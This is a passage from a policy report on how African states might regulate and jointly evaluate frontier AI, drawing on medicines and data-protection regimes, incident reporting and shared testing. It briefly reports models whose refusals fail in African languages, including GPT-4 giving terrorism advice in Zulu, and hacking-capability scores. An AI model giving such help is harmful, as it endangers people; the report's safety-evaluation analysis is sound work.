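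The authorities also agreed to develop a common African approach to strict enforcement, and at the next conference they will check whether they have kept their commitments. This resembles the reporting in the Malabo Convention, except that the reviewers will be fellow authorities who know how investigations run. The authorities still cannot sanction a member that falls behind. The declaration also says international partners may help with money and expertise, as long as this does not create new dependence on outsiders.

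Authorities in four African countries have acted separately against similar abuses by lending apps. Nigeria sanctioned the digital lender Soko Loan in 2021, Kenya fined two digital lenders in 2023, a Ugandan court jailed a lender's director in 2025, and Ghana's authority issued a public statement about such abuses. With a joint approach, sharing evidence would save work, and a lender that lost its licence in one country would find it harder to start again in another.

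SADC members also met in February 2026 to discuss forming a bloc of data protection authorities that would take part in international talks together. Later that month, authorities from 61 countries, including Burkina Faso, Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, signed a joint statement asking technology companies to stop AI systems from producing realistic images of people without their consent. The statement carries no penalty, but Burkina Faso's authority signed it alongside Ghana's and Nigeria's thirteen months after its government left ECOWAS.

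## How frontier AI rules differ from medicines and data law

Medicines regulators can stop a product before anyone sells it, while data protection authorities mostly investigate and fine organizations that are already operating. Each method suits what it regulates, because tablets pass through ports and pharmacies, and a company that holds personal data usually has an office, customers or revenue in the country. Frontier AI models share only some of these features, so a method that worked for medicines or data may fail for AI.

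### AI rules in Africa

African governments have written many plans for AI and few binding rules. The African Union adopted its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. States do not ratify the strategy, and it creates no obligations between them. *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, gives an implementation period of 2025 to 2030. According to AlgeriaTech, the first phase (2025 and 2026) covers national strategies and governance structures, and the African Union will review progress in 2027. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* notes that the strategy also calls for an African Charter on Trustworthy AI.

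The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) is as much about economic growth as about safety. Its foreword presents AI as a way to solve problems in health, farming, education and finance. In February 2026 the African Union Commission signed an agreement with Google on AI and cloud infrastructure, which the African Union (2026) announced as part of carrying out the strategy. The Commission, which would coordinate African AI rules, is therefore a partner of a company that those rules would cover.

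According to the OECD's list, 17 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted a national AI strategy by April 2026. Mauritius was first, in 2018, and 13 of the 17 adopted theirs in 2023 or later. The count is approximate because the OECD lists Lesotho both as having a strategy and as still working on one. Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) found that about 34 countries had no AI policy or roadmap in October 2025.

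Kenya has gone further than most by drafting a statute. Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill had its first reading on 2 April 2026, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). It would create an Artificial Intelligence Commissioner to sort AI systems into four classes, from minimal to unacceptable risk. High-risk systems are those used in critical sectors such as health care, finance, education and public administration. Companies that provide or use them would have to assess the risks and the effects on human rights before deployment. The Commissioner would review these assessments only for systems in the public sector, so a private hospital or bank would not need permission to start using a high-risk system.

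The Commissioner could inspect premises and systems, demand information and impose fines. TechCabal's *Kenya's AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026) reports that the Commissioner could also access training data. A company convicted of deploying a high-risk system without an assessment would face a fine of up to 5 million shillings, the same maximum as for administrative fines under Kenya's data protection law. A director who knew and did nothing could go to prison for up to two years.

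South Africa published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it sixteen days later. The draft would have created several new watchdogs and an insurance fund (Semafor, *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources*, 2026). The government withdrew it after the news site News24 found that some of the academic journals the draft cited did not exist (ITWeb, 2026). At least 10% of the academic references were fake, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, thought the drafters had most likely included AI-generated citations (Reuters, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources*, 2026). Another law firm, Fasken (2026), expects the next draft to go in much the same direction because a 2024 policy framework still stands. The ministry missed the false references before publication, and checking a developer's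 safety tests is far harder than checking whether a journal exists.

### AI rules elsewhere

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed binding rules. A set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the duties for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). High-risk AI inside products such as medical devices and toys has until August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models, including reporting and the extra duties for the largest models, kept their original dates, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's AI Office gained its full powers to investigate and penalize on 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

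The Council of Europe also has an AI convention, adopted in May 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members (BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, none of them African, and one ratification, from the European Union, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Because the European Union is not a Council of Europe member, the convention still needs four more ratifications, including at least three from members. Ratification has been about as slow as for the Malabo Convention, which received its first deposit a little over two years after adoption.

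Parties to the Council of Europe convention may also choose how to deal with private companies. The European Union declared that it would apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, and Norway declared that it would apply the convention's obligations to them. Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures". The convention could therefore enter into force without placing the same duties on developers in every country.

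In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarizes evidence and the dialogue brings governments together, but neither can make rules. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, formed an international network in November 2024, with Kenya as the only African founding member. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) sets out the US case against global governance of AI and for national sovereignty over the technology.

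Three US states have passed laws for the largest AI developers. Since January 2026, California's has required them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

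US federal policy on frontier AI depends on the companies' cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*) invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document calling for four layers of controls and auditing. President Trump described it as "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

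### Six features compared

A developer can release a model by hosting it on its own servers for customers to use over the internet, or by publishing its weights, the billions of numbers that encode what the model has learned. Anyone can copy published weights and run them on other computers. The table treats the two kinds of release separately because they have very different consequences for regulators.

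| Feature | Medicines | Personal data | Hosted AI model | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File to submit | Standard file on quality and clinical evidence | Registration form, sometimes an impact assessment | The developer's own framework and test results | The same, if the developer produces them |
| Gate before use | Marketing authorization, customs checks | Prior approval for some sensitive uses | The developer can withhold or withdraw the service | None after publication |
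| Holder of the evidence | The company, which must submit it | The organization that handles the data | The developer and governments it gives access to | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Time before the product changes | Often years | Varies | Months | A copy stays the same until someone retrains it |
| People at risk | Patients who take the product | People whose data the organization holds | Users, and outsiders in any country | Users, and outsiders in any country |
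| People able to test | Regulators and laboratories | Investigators and auditors | The developer and a few specialist teams | Specialist teams anywhere |

### A model has no standard file

ZaZiBoNa's assessors review files in a largely standard format, and most of the files are for generics, which they can compare with an approved original. A new frontier model has no approved original, so reviewing one is more like reviewing a new vaccine, which few African regulators can do alone.

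An AI model is also harder to assess than a vaccine. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) contrasts a drug compound, which has a known formula that scientists can test, with a model whose behaviour depends on further training, what users type and which other systems it connects to. A developer's tests of a model may not predict how it behaves inside a Nigerian bank's customer service system.

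A common file is still possible. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes one, adapted from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft.

1. Before training a model that will use more than a set amount of computing power, the developer applies for permission. The application covers the training timeline, the expected capabilities and the security measures.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one.
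3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that sets the conditions for its use and the safety measures that must continue after release.

Laws in California and New York require each developer to publish a safety framework, but developers write their own, so two companies can define the same danger differently. A regulator in Accra who read both frameworks would have no common scale for comparing the companies' models.

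### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing gate

The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 23 October 2026 and made the weights public on 4 November. After that, a regulator that objected to the model could do little beyond ordering Moonshot to close its own service in the country. Local users could still download the weights or use a copy that another company hosts abroad.

Regulators can recall a medicine because each bottle is a physical object they can trace. *Certified Safe* recounts the case of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that contained a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people in 1937. The company had shipped 633 crates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who recovered every remaining gallon. Inspectors could not recover every copy of a published AI model, because the original holder cannot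 know how many exist.

Developers who publish a model's weights can reduce its danger only before release. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi's training, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, which The Next Web published in October. The new model was still far better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33%, and other people can train a published model further on whatever its developer left out.

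Large models need expensive servers, so many people will use published weights through a hosting company or an app. A government can act against those businesses if they have staff or income in the country, much as Côte d'Ivoire ordered the Yango transport app to shut down. But this would not stop a criminal group from running the weights on servers rented abroad.

A hosted model's developer and the developer's home government control access to it. Londoño (2026) recounts in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that after Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models in 2026, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them. Anthropic found the restriction too complex to apply user by user, so it shut the models down for everyone, and Fable stayed offline for weeks. The episode shows that a government can quickly stop a hosted model worldwide. The rule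 barred every non-American user in Lagos or Nairobi, and no African government had a part in the decision.

An African country could block a hosted service, but a provider has little reason to fear losing a small market. The OECD notes that governments have few ways to influence foreign AI systems, and lists taxes on local revenue and conditions for market access. Some African markets are large enough to give governments leverage, as Nigeria's $220 million penalty on Meta suggests. A country with few paying customers might instead lose the service, as a medicine company may stay out of a market where sales would not cover the fee.

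### Who has the evidence and who can check it

Like an AI developer, a medicines company holds most of the evidence about its product, but it must hand that evidence over to get permission to sell. Regulators can then visit the factory and test samples bought from a shop. No African regulator has a comparable way to make a foreign AI developer submit its internal tests. The Kenyan Commissioner could legally demand information, but a company with no office in Kenya could ignore the demand unless it wanted to keep its Kenyan customers.

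Even the evidence that governments collect does not reach other countries. Under the June order, the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, leads the development of a classified test of hacking ability, and its director decides which models are dangerous enough for review. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers as appropriate. In September 2026, the US advocacy group ARI published a coalition letter asking the president to make the review framework public (ARI 2026). Londoño makes a similar complaint about the Fable shutdown, saying it rested on verbal evidence, with no expert report and no public standard for what would make a model safe.

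A regulator can rely on a foreign regulator's assessment only if it can read it. South Africa could do this with medicines because it received the assessments unredacted. If the best tests of frontier models are secret, a regulator in Pretoria would have no report to read, and would have to accept the word of a foreign intelligence agency or test the model from the outside.

Models with published weights are the easiest to inspect, although they are also the hardest to withdraw. An African university or regulator with enough computing power can examine Kimi K3.1 Pro directly and repeat another country's tests without Moonshot's cooperation.

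Computing power and skills are scarce, however. The OECD drew on a workshop in Nairobi with officials from 12 African countries and found that most countries have regulators with relevant powers but limited technical capacity to assess AI risks. South Sudan's small medicines office could at least join a review with experienced neighbours. AI regulators also have no equivalent of the WHO maturity levels to show which of them could lead a review.

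Some dangers are also much easier to test for than others. Just Security's commentary argues that hacking suits a threshold because a model either exploits a software flaw or does not. Tests of whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or encourage self-harm are more contested. Regulators also have to check whether foreign test results hold at home, as they check whether a medicine's trial findings apply to their own patients. African languages are underrepresented in most commercial models' training data, so a model that refuses a harmful request in English may not refuse it in Hausa. African testers are better placed than a developer's staff in California or Beijing to supply evidence of how models behave in these languages.

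### Review times and release intervals

ZaZiBoNa's median joint review took 12 months, whereas a leading American AI model stays current for roughly four. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic had just returned Claude Fable 5 to the public and OpenAI was delaying GPT-5.6. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and by 17 November OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to American chips, so its current gap is probably closer to six months.

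Dividing the length of a review by the interval between releases gives the number of newer versions that would appear before the review ended.

| Procedure | Length | New versions, one every four months | New versions, one every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZaZiBoNa joint review | 365 days | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| ZaZiBoNa review and national step on schedule | 491 days | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Continental listing pilot, target | 210 days | 1.7 | 1.1 |
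| US voluntary access before release | 30 days | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A generic medicine is unchanged after a 491-day wait, but an AI model would be four versions out of date by then, and most users would have moved to its successors. Only the 30-day American window fits comfortably between releases. Thirty days is enough to run a set of prepared tests, but hardly enough for assessors from nine countries to hold a discussion.

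A regulator could try to save time by reviewing one version of a model fully and checking only the changes in the next, as medicines regulators do when a company changes its factory or ingredients. This method assumes that the new version resembles the old one. Kimi's jump on the hacking test from 33% to 81% shows how wrong that assumption can be, and a regulator cannot tell from a version number whether a change is small. *Certified Safe* raises the same difficulty with emergent capabilities, which are abilities that appear suddenly as models grow.

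ZaZiBoNa's 12-month review time is a limited guide to how long an AI review would take. Much of that time was probably spent waiting, since South Africa's assessors needed only about 85 hours for a full review of a generic medicine. An AI review body with permanent staff could avoid the queues, though running the tests may still take weeks.

### Harm to people who never used the model

A bad medicine mainly harms the people who take it, so a country that refuses one protects its own patients, except those who get it from smugglers. Data law is similar because it applies according to whose records an organization holds.

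Some harms from frontier AI fall on people who do not use it. If someone in one country uses a model to break into a hospital's computers in another, the refusal of the hospital's government to allow the model at home does not protect the hospital. Only controls on the model's release, or controls in the attacker's country, would have helped. Every country therefore depends on the strictness of the few that host developers. This is the biggest difference between AI and the African medicines programmes, in which each state can protect its own population whatever its neighbours decide.

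Refusing a model may even make a country less safe. The June order is meant to give American defenders, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, access to advanced models so they can find and fix flaws in their own software. It does not mention hospitals abroad. A Malawian hospital may face the same attackers without early access to the same tools, and a Malawian ban on the model would widen that gap.

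Other harms stay within borders and resemble those data authorities already handle. A lending app may reject people unfairly, an employer may screen applicants with a biased tool, or someone may circulate a fake intimate image. The European Union's ban on systems that create such images applies from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Kenya's Bill would make it an offence to distribute harmful synthetic media of a person without their consent. A national authority can identify the victim and often a local business or individual responsible, so it doesn't need access to the model's weights.

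### Arguments over licensing AI like medicines

The United States came close to adopting an "FDA for AI" in 2026. In May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that new models might go through a process and be released once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes objections from technology companies and other parts of the White House. An earlier draft of the executive order had a 90-day review. The signed version shortened the review to 30 days, kept it voluntary and added the clause against licensing.

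*Certified Safe* makes the most detailed case for approval before release. Developers build frontier models in similar stages, which gives a regulator natural points to intervene. Few companies can afford to train these models, so the regulator would have few applicants. Approval also forces a developer to share what it knows about its model, and checks during development can protect the weights from theft. The 1937 elixir poisoning supports the argument, since the manufacturer had tested the product's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. A year later Congress required evidence of safety before sale. Regulators had only 60 days to refuse a drug until a 1962 law extended this to 180 days and required proof that drugs worked.

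The aviation example is less conclusive. *Certified Safe* credits aircraft certification with keeping deaths in American commercial aviation to only two since 2010. But pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed, and aircraft designs change much more slowly than AI models.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that approval rules would survive a challenge under the US Constitution, and that requiring developers to present a safety case before they begin would reduce surprises after release. This matters to other countries mainly because most leading developers are American, but it leaves questions about developers elsewhere unresolved.

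Supporters' best argument for compulsory review is that a voluntary system cannot bind a reckless developer or one that changes its mind. The argument appears in a Just Security commentary, which proposes compulsory review for hacking ability, where tests are most reliable. A compulsory American review would still not reach Moonshot before it published Kimi's weights in China.

Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that a government able to block models will use that power for politics. Officials could punish companies they dislike, and large companies could shape the rules in their own favor. Londoño considers the danger greater because AI systems produce speech, and argues that the Fable shutdown showed the voluntary scheme is already de facto licensing, without the published reasons and rights of appeal that a formal system would provide.

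That episode is better evidence against secret, improvised control than against licensing itself. Londoño would prefer Congress to write a statute limited to significant risks, with clear criteria and oversight. Just Security's commentary also calls for review based on a testable threshold, so the two disagree more about whether developers should have to wait for permission than about how to measure danger.

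There are also practical objections, and *Certified Safe* lists the main ones. A company could use an unapproved model internally. Regulators may not be able to write a complete list of safety requirements or design reliable experiments for each. A computing-power threshold may cover harmless models, and the approval process could slow innovation. The difficulty of specifying and testing safety requirements is the most serious objection, because approval means little if the tests miss the danger. Reliable tests may be possible for hacking, but a licence based on those alone would provide no evidence about other risks.

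*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the FDA's regulation of AI medical devices highest for accountability among the systems it examined. Most of those devices are narrow programs that reviewers can still assess, and the FDA can recall them. But the FDA's checks are weaker after approval than before, because it relies heavily on manufacturers to report problems. This weakness would matter more for general-purpose models, which gain new uses after release.

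African governments have a different stake in this argument from the companies and officials in Washington. They would pay none of the cost of an American licence and could gain from the regulator's reports if it published them, but they would have no say in its decisions. The European Medicines Agency's work is useful to South Africa because South Africa can read it and then decide for itself.

### Which rules suit which parts of AI

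Testing a hosted model before release is the part of AI regulation most like medicines regulation. One company controls each version, a regulator can set requirements for it, and the company can hold it back if it fails. Review also needs scarce experts whose work could serve many countries, which was the reason for joint assessment of medicines in southern Africa. The resemblance is strongest for hacking risks and weaker for dangers that lack reliable tests. African regulators would also need developers or their governments to grant access to the models, whereas a medicines company must apply to regulators if it wants to sell.

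Rules on how organizations use AI are closer to data law. Kenya's Bill has the same main parts as a data protection statute: a commissioner, impact assessments, a public register, a complaints procedure and a capped fine. The fine would mean little to a frontier developer. The OECD recommends that governments with limited capacity strengthen existing regulators before creating new ones, which is sound advice for regulating AI use. A data protection authority that already investigates lending apps can find that a lender treated applicants unfairly without understanding a model's weights.

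AI incident reporting has features of both medicines regulation and data law. New York's 72-hour deadline matches the GDPR's deadline for reporting a data breach. The purpose of incident reporting is similar to that of drug safety monitoring, in which reports from many places reveal a danger that no single hospital would notice. A small country can contribute reports even if it cannot test a model.

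Medicines regulation and data law have no method for controlling AI model weights that anyone can copy once they are published, or for dealing with attacks that use a model against people in countries that never approved it. A medicines regulator can recall a product and a data authority can order a company to delete its records, but both orders work only if the authorities can identify who holds the product or records. For these risks, the decisions that matter are made before publication, in the few countries where developers train their models, so African states would have to influence them from outside.

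## Coordination designs for frontier AI among unequal states

African governments cannot decide whether a company in California or Beijing trains or publishes a model, but they can pool what they learn about it and set terms for its use at home. The medicines and data programmes suggest five designs for doing so, which a group of states could adopt one at a time.

| Design | Programme it copies | Who has to agree first |
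|---|---|---|
| Share evaluation work before any treaty | ZaZiBoNa's start by memorandum | Heads of the agencies taking part |
| Assess a model jointly, or rely on a few reference institutes, and decide nationally | ZaZiBoNa, the continental listing pilot, South Africa's reliance reviews | The agencies, and whoever makes each national decision |
| Adopt a narrow act on incident reports and access to evaluations | ECOWAS data act | Heads of state of one bloc |
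| Reserve test results, training and early warnings for participants | African Medicines Agency | The states that contribute |
| Set a common market condition and investigate companies together | Marketing authorization, the data authorities' roadmap | Regulators of the organizations that buy AI |

### Positions of governments, researchers and institutes

African governments talk about AI mainly as a source of economic growth. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches and statements from ten governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the Union. They rated the emphasis on development as high in every strategy, but the emphasis on safety as high only in Nigeria's and Morocco's and low in six. The risks governments discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and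 lost jobs, and they said little about the most capable models. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements of a small sample, but a plan for coordination probably has the best chance if it helps with fraud and cyberattacks, which ministers already worry about.

African researchers want more than this. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, cite an international index in which only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. They propose an African AI safety institute, an early warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum with a mandate of at least ten years. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, propose a regional task force, because national institutions can take two years or more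 to build. They want the Africa AI Council, an initiative of the 40-country alliance Smart Africa, to convene a temporary working group of experts and then arrange for the permanent task force to be set up. They leave open which institution would host it. They expect the Council to avoid heavily regulatory positions, so it may be reluctant to sponsor the task force.

The government institutes that test advanced AI models concentrate on evaluation methods. Kenya is the only African member of their ten-member network, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. It then took a name that refers to measurement, evaluation and science, abbreviated NAAIMES, and the UK government became its coordinator. NAAIMES (2026) describes its work as strengthening the science behind evaluations. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) objects that such institutes,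 with average budgets of $10 million, watch only for frontier dangers and have no tools for the harm AI already does in poorer countries. Tech Policy Press' *Why the global AI safety agenda cannot see African harms* adds that Africa needs institutions that produce their own safety evidence, as well as a seat at existing meetings.

These agendas overlap more than the criticism suggests. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* that a badly specified goal makes a model go wrong for the same mathematical reasons in Lagos as in London. But unfamiliar languages and conditions may expose the fault sooner. A British institute could therefore learn something about the model itself from a test in Hausa, which gives African evaluators something to trade.

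### Sharing evaluation work before a treaty

ZaZiBoNa's four founding regulators needed only memoranda to start, and AI evaluators could also begin with one. Kenya's AI Safety Institute, a university group in South Africa and the data protection authorities of Ghana and Senegal might sign it. The Kenyan institute could test whether a model helps with mobile money fraud in Kiswahili, while the South African group tests the model's hacking ability. The signatories would begin with models already on sale, which require no special access, and could run the tests with Inspect, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute. After each round they would exchange data, and each would publish its own conclusions.

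The international network has run three joint exercises of this kind, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) worked out each institute's role from the published reports. In the February exercise, Singapore ran all the tests for ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide for marking answers, while Kenya marked and analysed the answers in Kiswahili.

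Kenya did more in July, when it built new tests on fraud, phishing and impersonation for an exercise on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps using other software. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led, and there is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises. The automated scorers that the lead institutes supplied were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

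Lack of money cannot fully explain this, because Canada has no record of running a model either. Both countries may have chosen their roles. But an evaluator who only writes questions and marks answers cannot repeat the test when a new version appears, and medicines regulators that attend joint reviews as observers face a similar problem. A memorandum could prevent it by settling the terms at the start. Adan and colleagues suggest these:

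- Each participant leads at least one group of tests, including the scoring.
- Each gets direct access to the models and to computing power, and not only through the lead institute's platform.
- The participants write down how long access lasts and how to renew it, and it runs for several years.
- Somebody checks the automated scorers in every language.
- Participants may publish separately and keep using the tests they helped build.

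They judged that Kenya's part in the July exercise partly met three of these terms and failed the one on direct access. The public record does not show how long Kenya's access was meant to last.

Simple tests are affordable. Ireri and colleagues put the minimum price of the best hosted models in early 2026 at $10 per million units of output text. At that price, a test that produces 50 million units would cost $500, and running it in ten languages on three models would cost $15,000, not counting input text and failed attempts. Running the largest open models on one's own computers takes a cluster that costs $40,000 to $300,000 or more even second-hand, so several countries would have good reason to share one.

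The scheme could fail the way ZaZiBoNa nearly did in some countries, where regulators had few staff to spare and put national work first. Companies can also easily hire away AI evaluators. An agency that treats shared testing as an extra duty would probably drop out after a round or two.

### Joint assessment with national decisions

Once evaluators trust one another's tests, their governments can act on the results. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends the same order: exchange methods and run joint evaluations first, then gradually explore mutual recognition of results. A joint assessment could run like this:

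1. The states agree on what they need to know, such as whether a model helps with hacking or with fraud in their main languages.
2. Two teams run the tests, and another repeats a sample of them.
3. Evaluators from all the states discuss the results and write one report, which also lists what the tests could not settle.
4. Each government makes its own decision.

Few African governments could decide whether a company may sell a general-purpose model, so they would instead set rules for the uses they control. A finance ministry, for example, could keep a model out of tax offices, and a central bank could set terms for connecting one to customers' accounts.

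A state with no evaluators could rely on reports from a few reference institutes abroad, much as South Africa's medicines regulator uses European assessments. It would still have to check that the institutes tested the version sold locally, with the same safeguards, and that the findings hold in its own languages. Wiaterek and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu.

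Experience with medicines regulation supports both routes. Reliance saved South Africa's assessors most of their time, and four countries acted quickly on the continental list. But many other regulators repeated the whole review because nobody had told them how to handle local details. An AI scheme should therefore have a national checklist for these details before its first review.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that AI institutes will harmonize their tests as they gain experience, and compares their work with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's inspectors have treaty rights to check nuclear material, whereas the institutes mostly depend on developers' consent. A joint report might have to record that a developer refused access, and governments should agree beforehand how to treat a model in that case.

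### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from any institute's records. Suppose ten states want to assess the same model and a full assessment takes 40 staff-weeks. If each works alone, the total is

10 × 40 = 400 staff-weeks

A joint review takes 60 staff-weeks, more than one national review because the teams have to agree on tests and write for ten governments. Each state then spends 3 staff-weeks on its own check:

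60 + 10 × 3 = 90 staff-weeks

The states save 310 staff-weeks, or 78%, and large errors in these guesses would not erase the saving. By the break-even rule for joint medicines reviews, the joint route takes less staff time than working separately for any number of states above 60 ÷ (40 − 3) = 1.6, so two are enough. With ten states, it would still save time if the joint work took six times as many staff-weeks.

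If three developers each released a new version every four months, there would be nine assessments a year. A state working alone would need 360 staff-weeks, or about eight full-time evaluators. In the joint scheme, its share would be 81 staff-weeks, or fewer than two full-time evaluators.

The calendar is less forgiving. Let *R* be the number of weeks between versions, *J* the length of the joint review and *N* the length of the national step. The time for which a national decision applies to the newest version is

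*R* − *J* − *N*

Four months is about 17 weeks, and ten evaluators could finish 60 staff-weeks of work in six.

| Situation | Joint review | National step | Weeks left before the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt national step | 6 weeks | 3 weeks | 8 |
| Slow national step | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | −1 |
| National checks during the joint review | 6 weeks | No extra time | 11 |
| Access four weeks before release, prompt national step | 6 weeks | 3 weeks | 12 |

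The slow national step might be a committee that meets once a quarter. It adds no staff time, so the calculated saving is still 310 staff-weeks. But the states decide a week after the new version comes out, and if they start again with each release, they will always be ruling on a model that the developer has just replaced. A state with four evaluators of its own could have finished alone in ten weeks, eight weeks sooner than the slow joint route.

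The joint recommendation could take effect in each country after three weeks unless the government objects. Every government would keep its power to refuse, but a committee that failed to meet would no longer hold up the decision. The medicines programmes set deadlines but had no such default, and regulators missed them. National law would have to allow this default, and changing the law could take years in some countries.

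The states also have to decide how to review each new version. Repeating the whole review would take 90 staff-weeks per version, or 270 a year for a developer that releases three. Testing later versions only for changes would take 20 staff-weeks plus 1 per state, or 30 per version, which would bring the year's total to 150. But a new version could be much more dangerous than the last, so the states could run a short set of hacking and fraud tests on every version and start a full review whenever a score rises by more than an agreed amount.

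### A narrow act on incidents and evaluations

A treaty on all of AI would probably have the same problem as the Malabo Convention, where a government that wanted one chapter had to accept the others. A narrower text could cover only reports of serious incidents and access to evaluations. ECOWAS could adopt it as a supplementary act, which binds members without ratification.

The act could require each government to name one office to receive incident reports and pass them to the other members within 72 hours. Some countries already have a computer incident response team that could do this. The act could also require companies to send that office a copy of any incident report they file in California or New York, if the incident might affect people in the region. Sending a copy takes almost no effort, so even countries with small markets can reasonably ask for one. Members would also share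 the evaluations they hold, leaving out details that would help attackers.

The American thresholds for severe harm are too high to define a serious incident in a small economy. California's law covers harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage, and New York's covers harm to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. A country with an economy of $10 billion would have to lose a tenth of its yearly output to reach the financial threshold. Ireri and colleagues, who compare these laws, propose measuring severe harm against 5% of a country's GDP, which would be $500 million for that country. Even that is too high for routine warnings between neighbours, since a fraud that emptied thousands of mobile money accounts would fall far below it. The act could use the 5% level for emergencies and a much lower one for ordinary reports.

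The ECOWAS data act gives mixed evidence for this design. Several governments copied it and ECOWAS revised it without new ratifications, but four members still had no data law after fourteen years. Incident reporting requires less of a government than a data law, because it needs only an office with a few people on call. A failure to report would also be easier to notice, since a neighbouring state will know if a well-publicized attack is missing from the reports.

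The act would not cover Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, although criminals can operate from there as easily as from anywhere else. A clause could let these and other non-members join the reporting system by exchanging letters. SADC, which prefers voluntary texts, could put the same duties into a model law, but it could not then enforce them against a government that failed to report.

The drafters would also have to keep other subjects out, which the Malabo Convention's drafters did not do. Ministries will want to add jobs, culture and data ownership to any text about AI, and each addition gives someone a reason to delay it.

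### Benefits for participants

The African Medicines Agency reserves some services for states that have joined its treaty. A group of states working on AI could similarly reserve detailed test results, training places and time on shared computers for those that contribute. Instead of money, a small country could contribute a team that tests models in its own languages, which the other members may be unable to do.

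Wiaterek and colleagues argue that states absent from international forums will miss crucial facts about AI risks, because nobody will volunteer them. Developers may also limit access to their models. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organizations access for defensive work, as Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) describes. A group of states could ask for its incident response teams to join such a programme, and would have a stronger case than one small state asking alone.

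Urgent warnings should go to everyone. If Ghana knew that criminals were using a model to attack a banking system and did not tell Togo because Togo had not joined, the criminals could reach Ghanaian customers through a Togolese bank. Members could get the technical file and an analyst's help, while other states got the alert and basic instructions. The early warning system that Segun and colleagues propose is also meant for journalists and community peacebuilders, who need to know quickly when a fake video is spreading in Oromo or Kiswahili.

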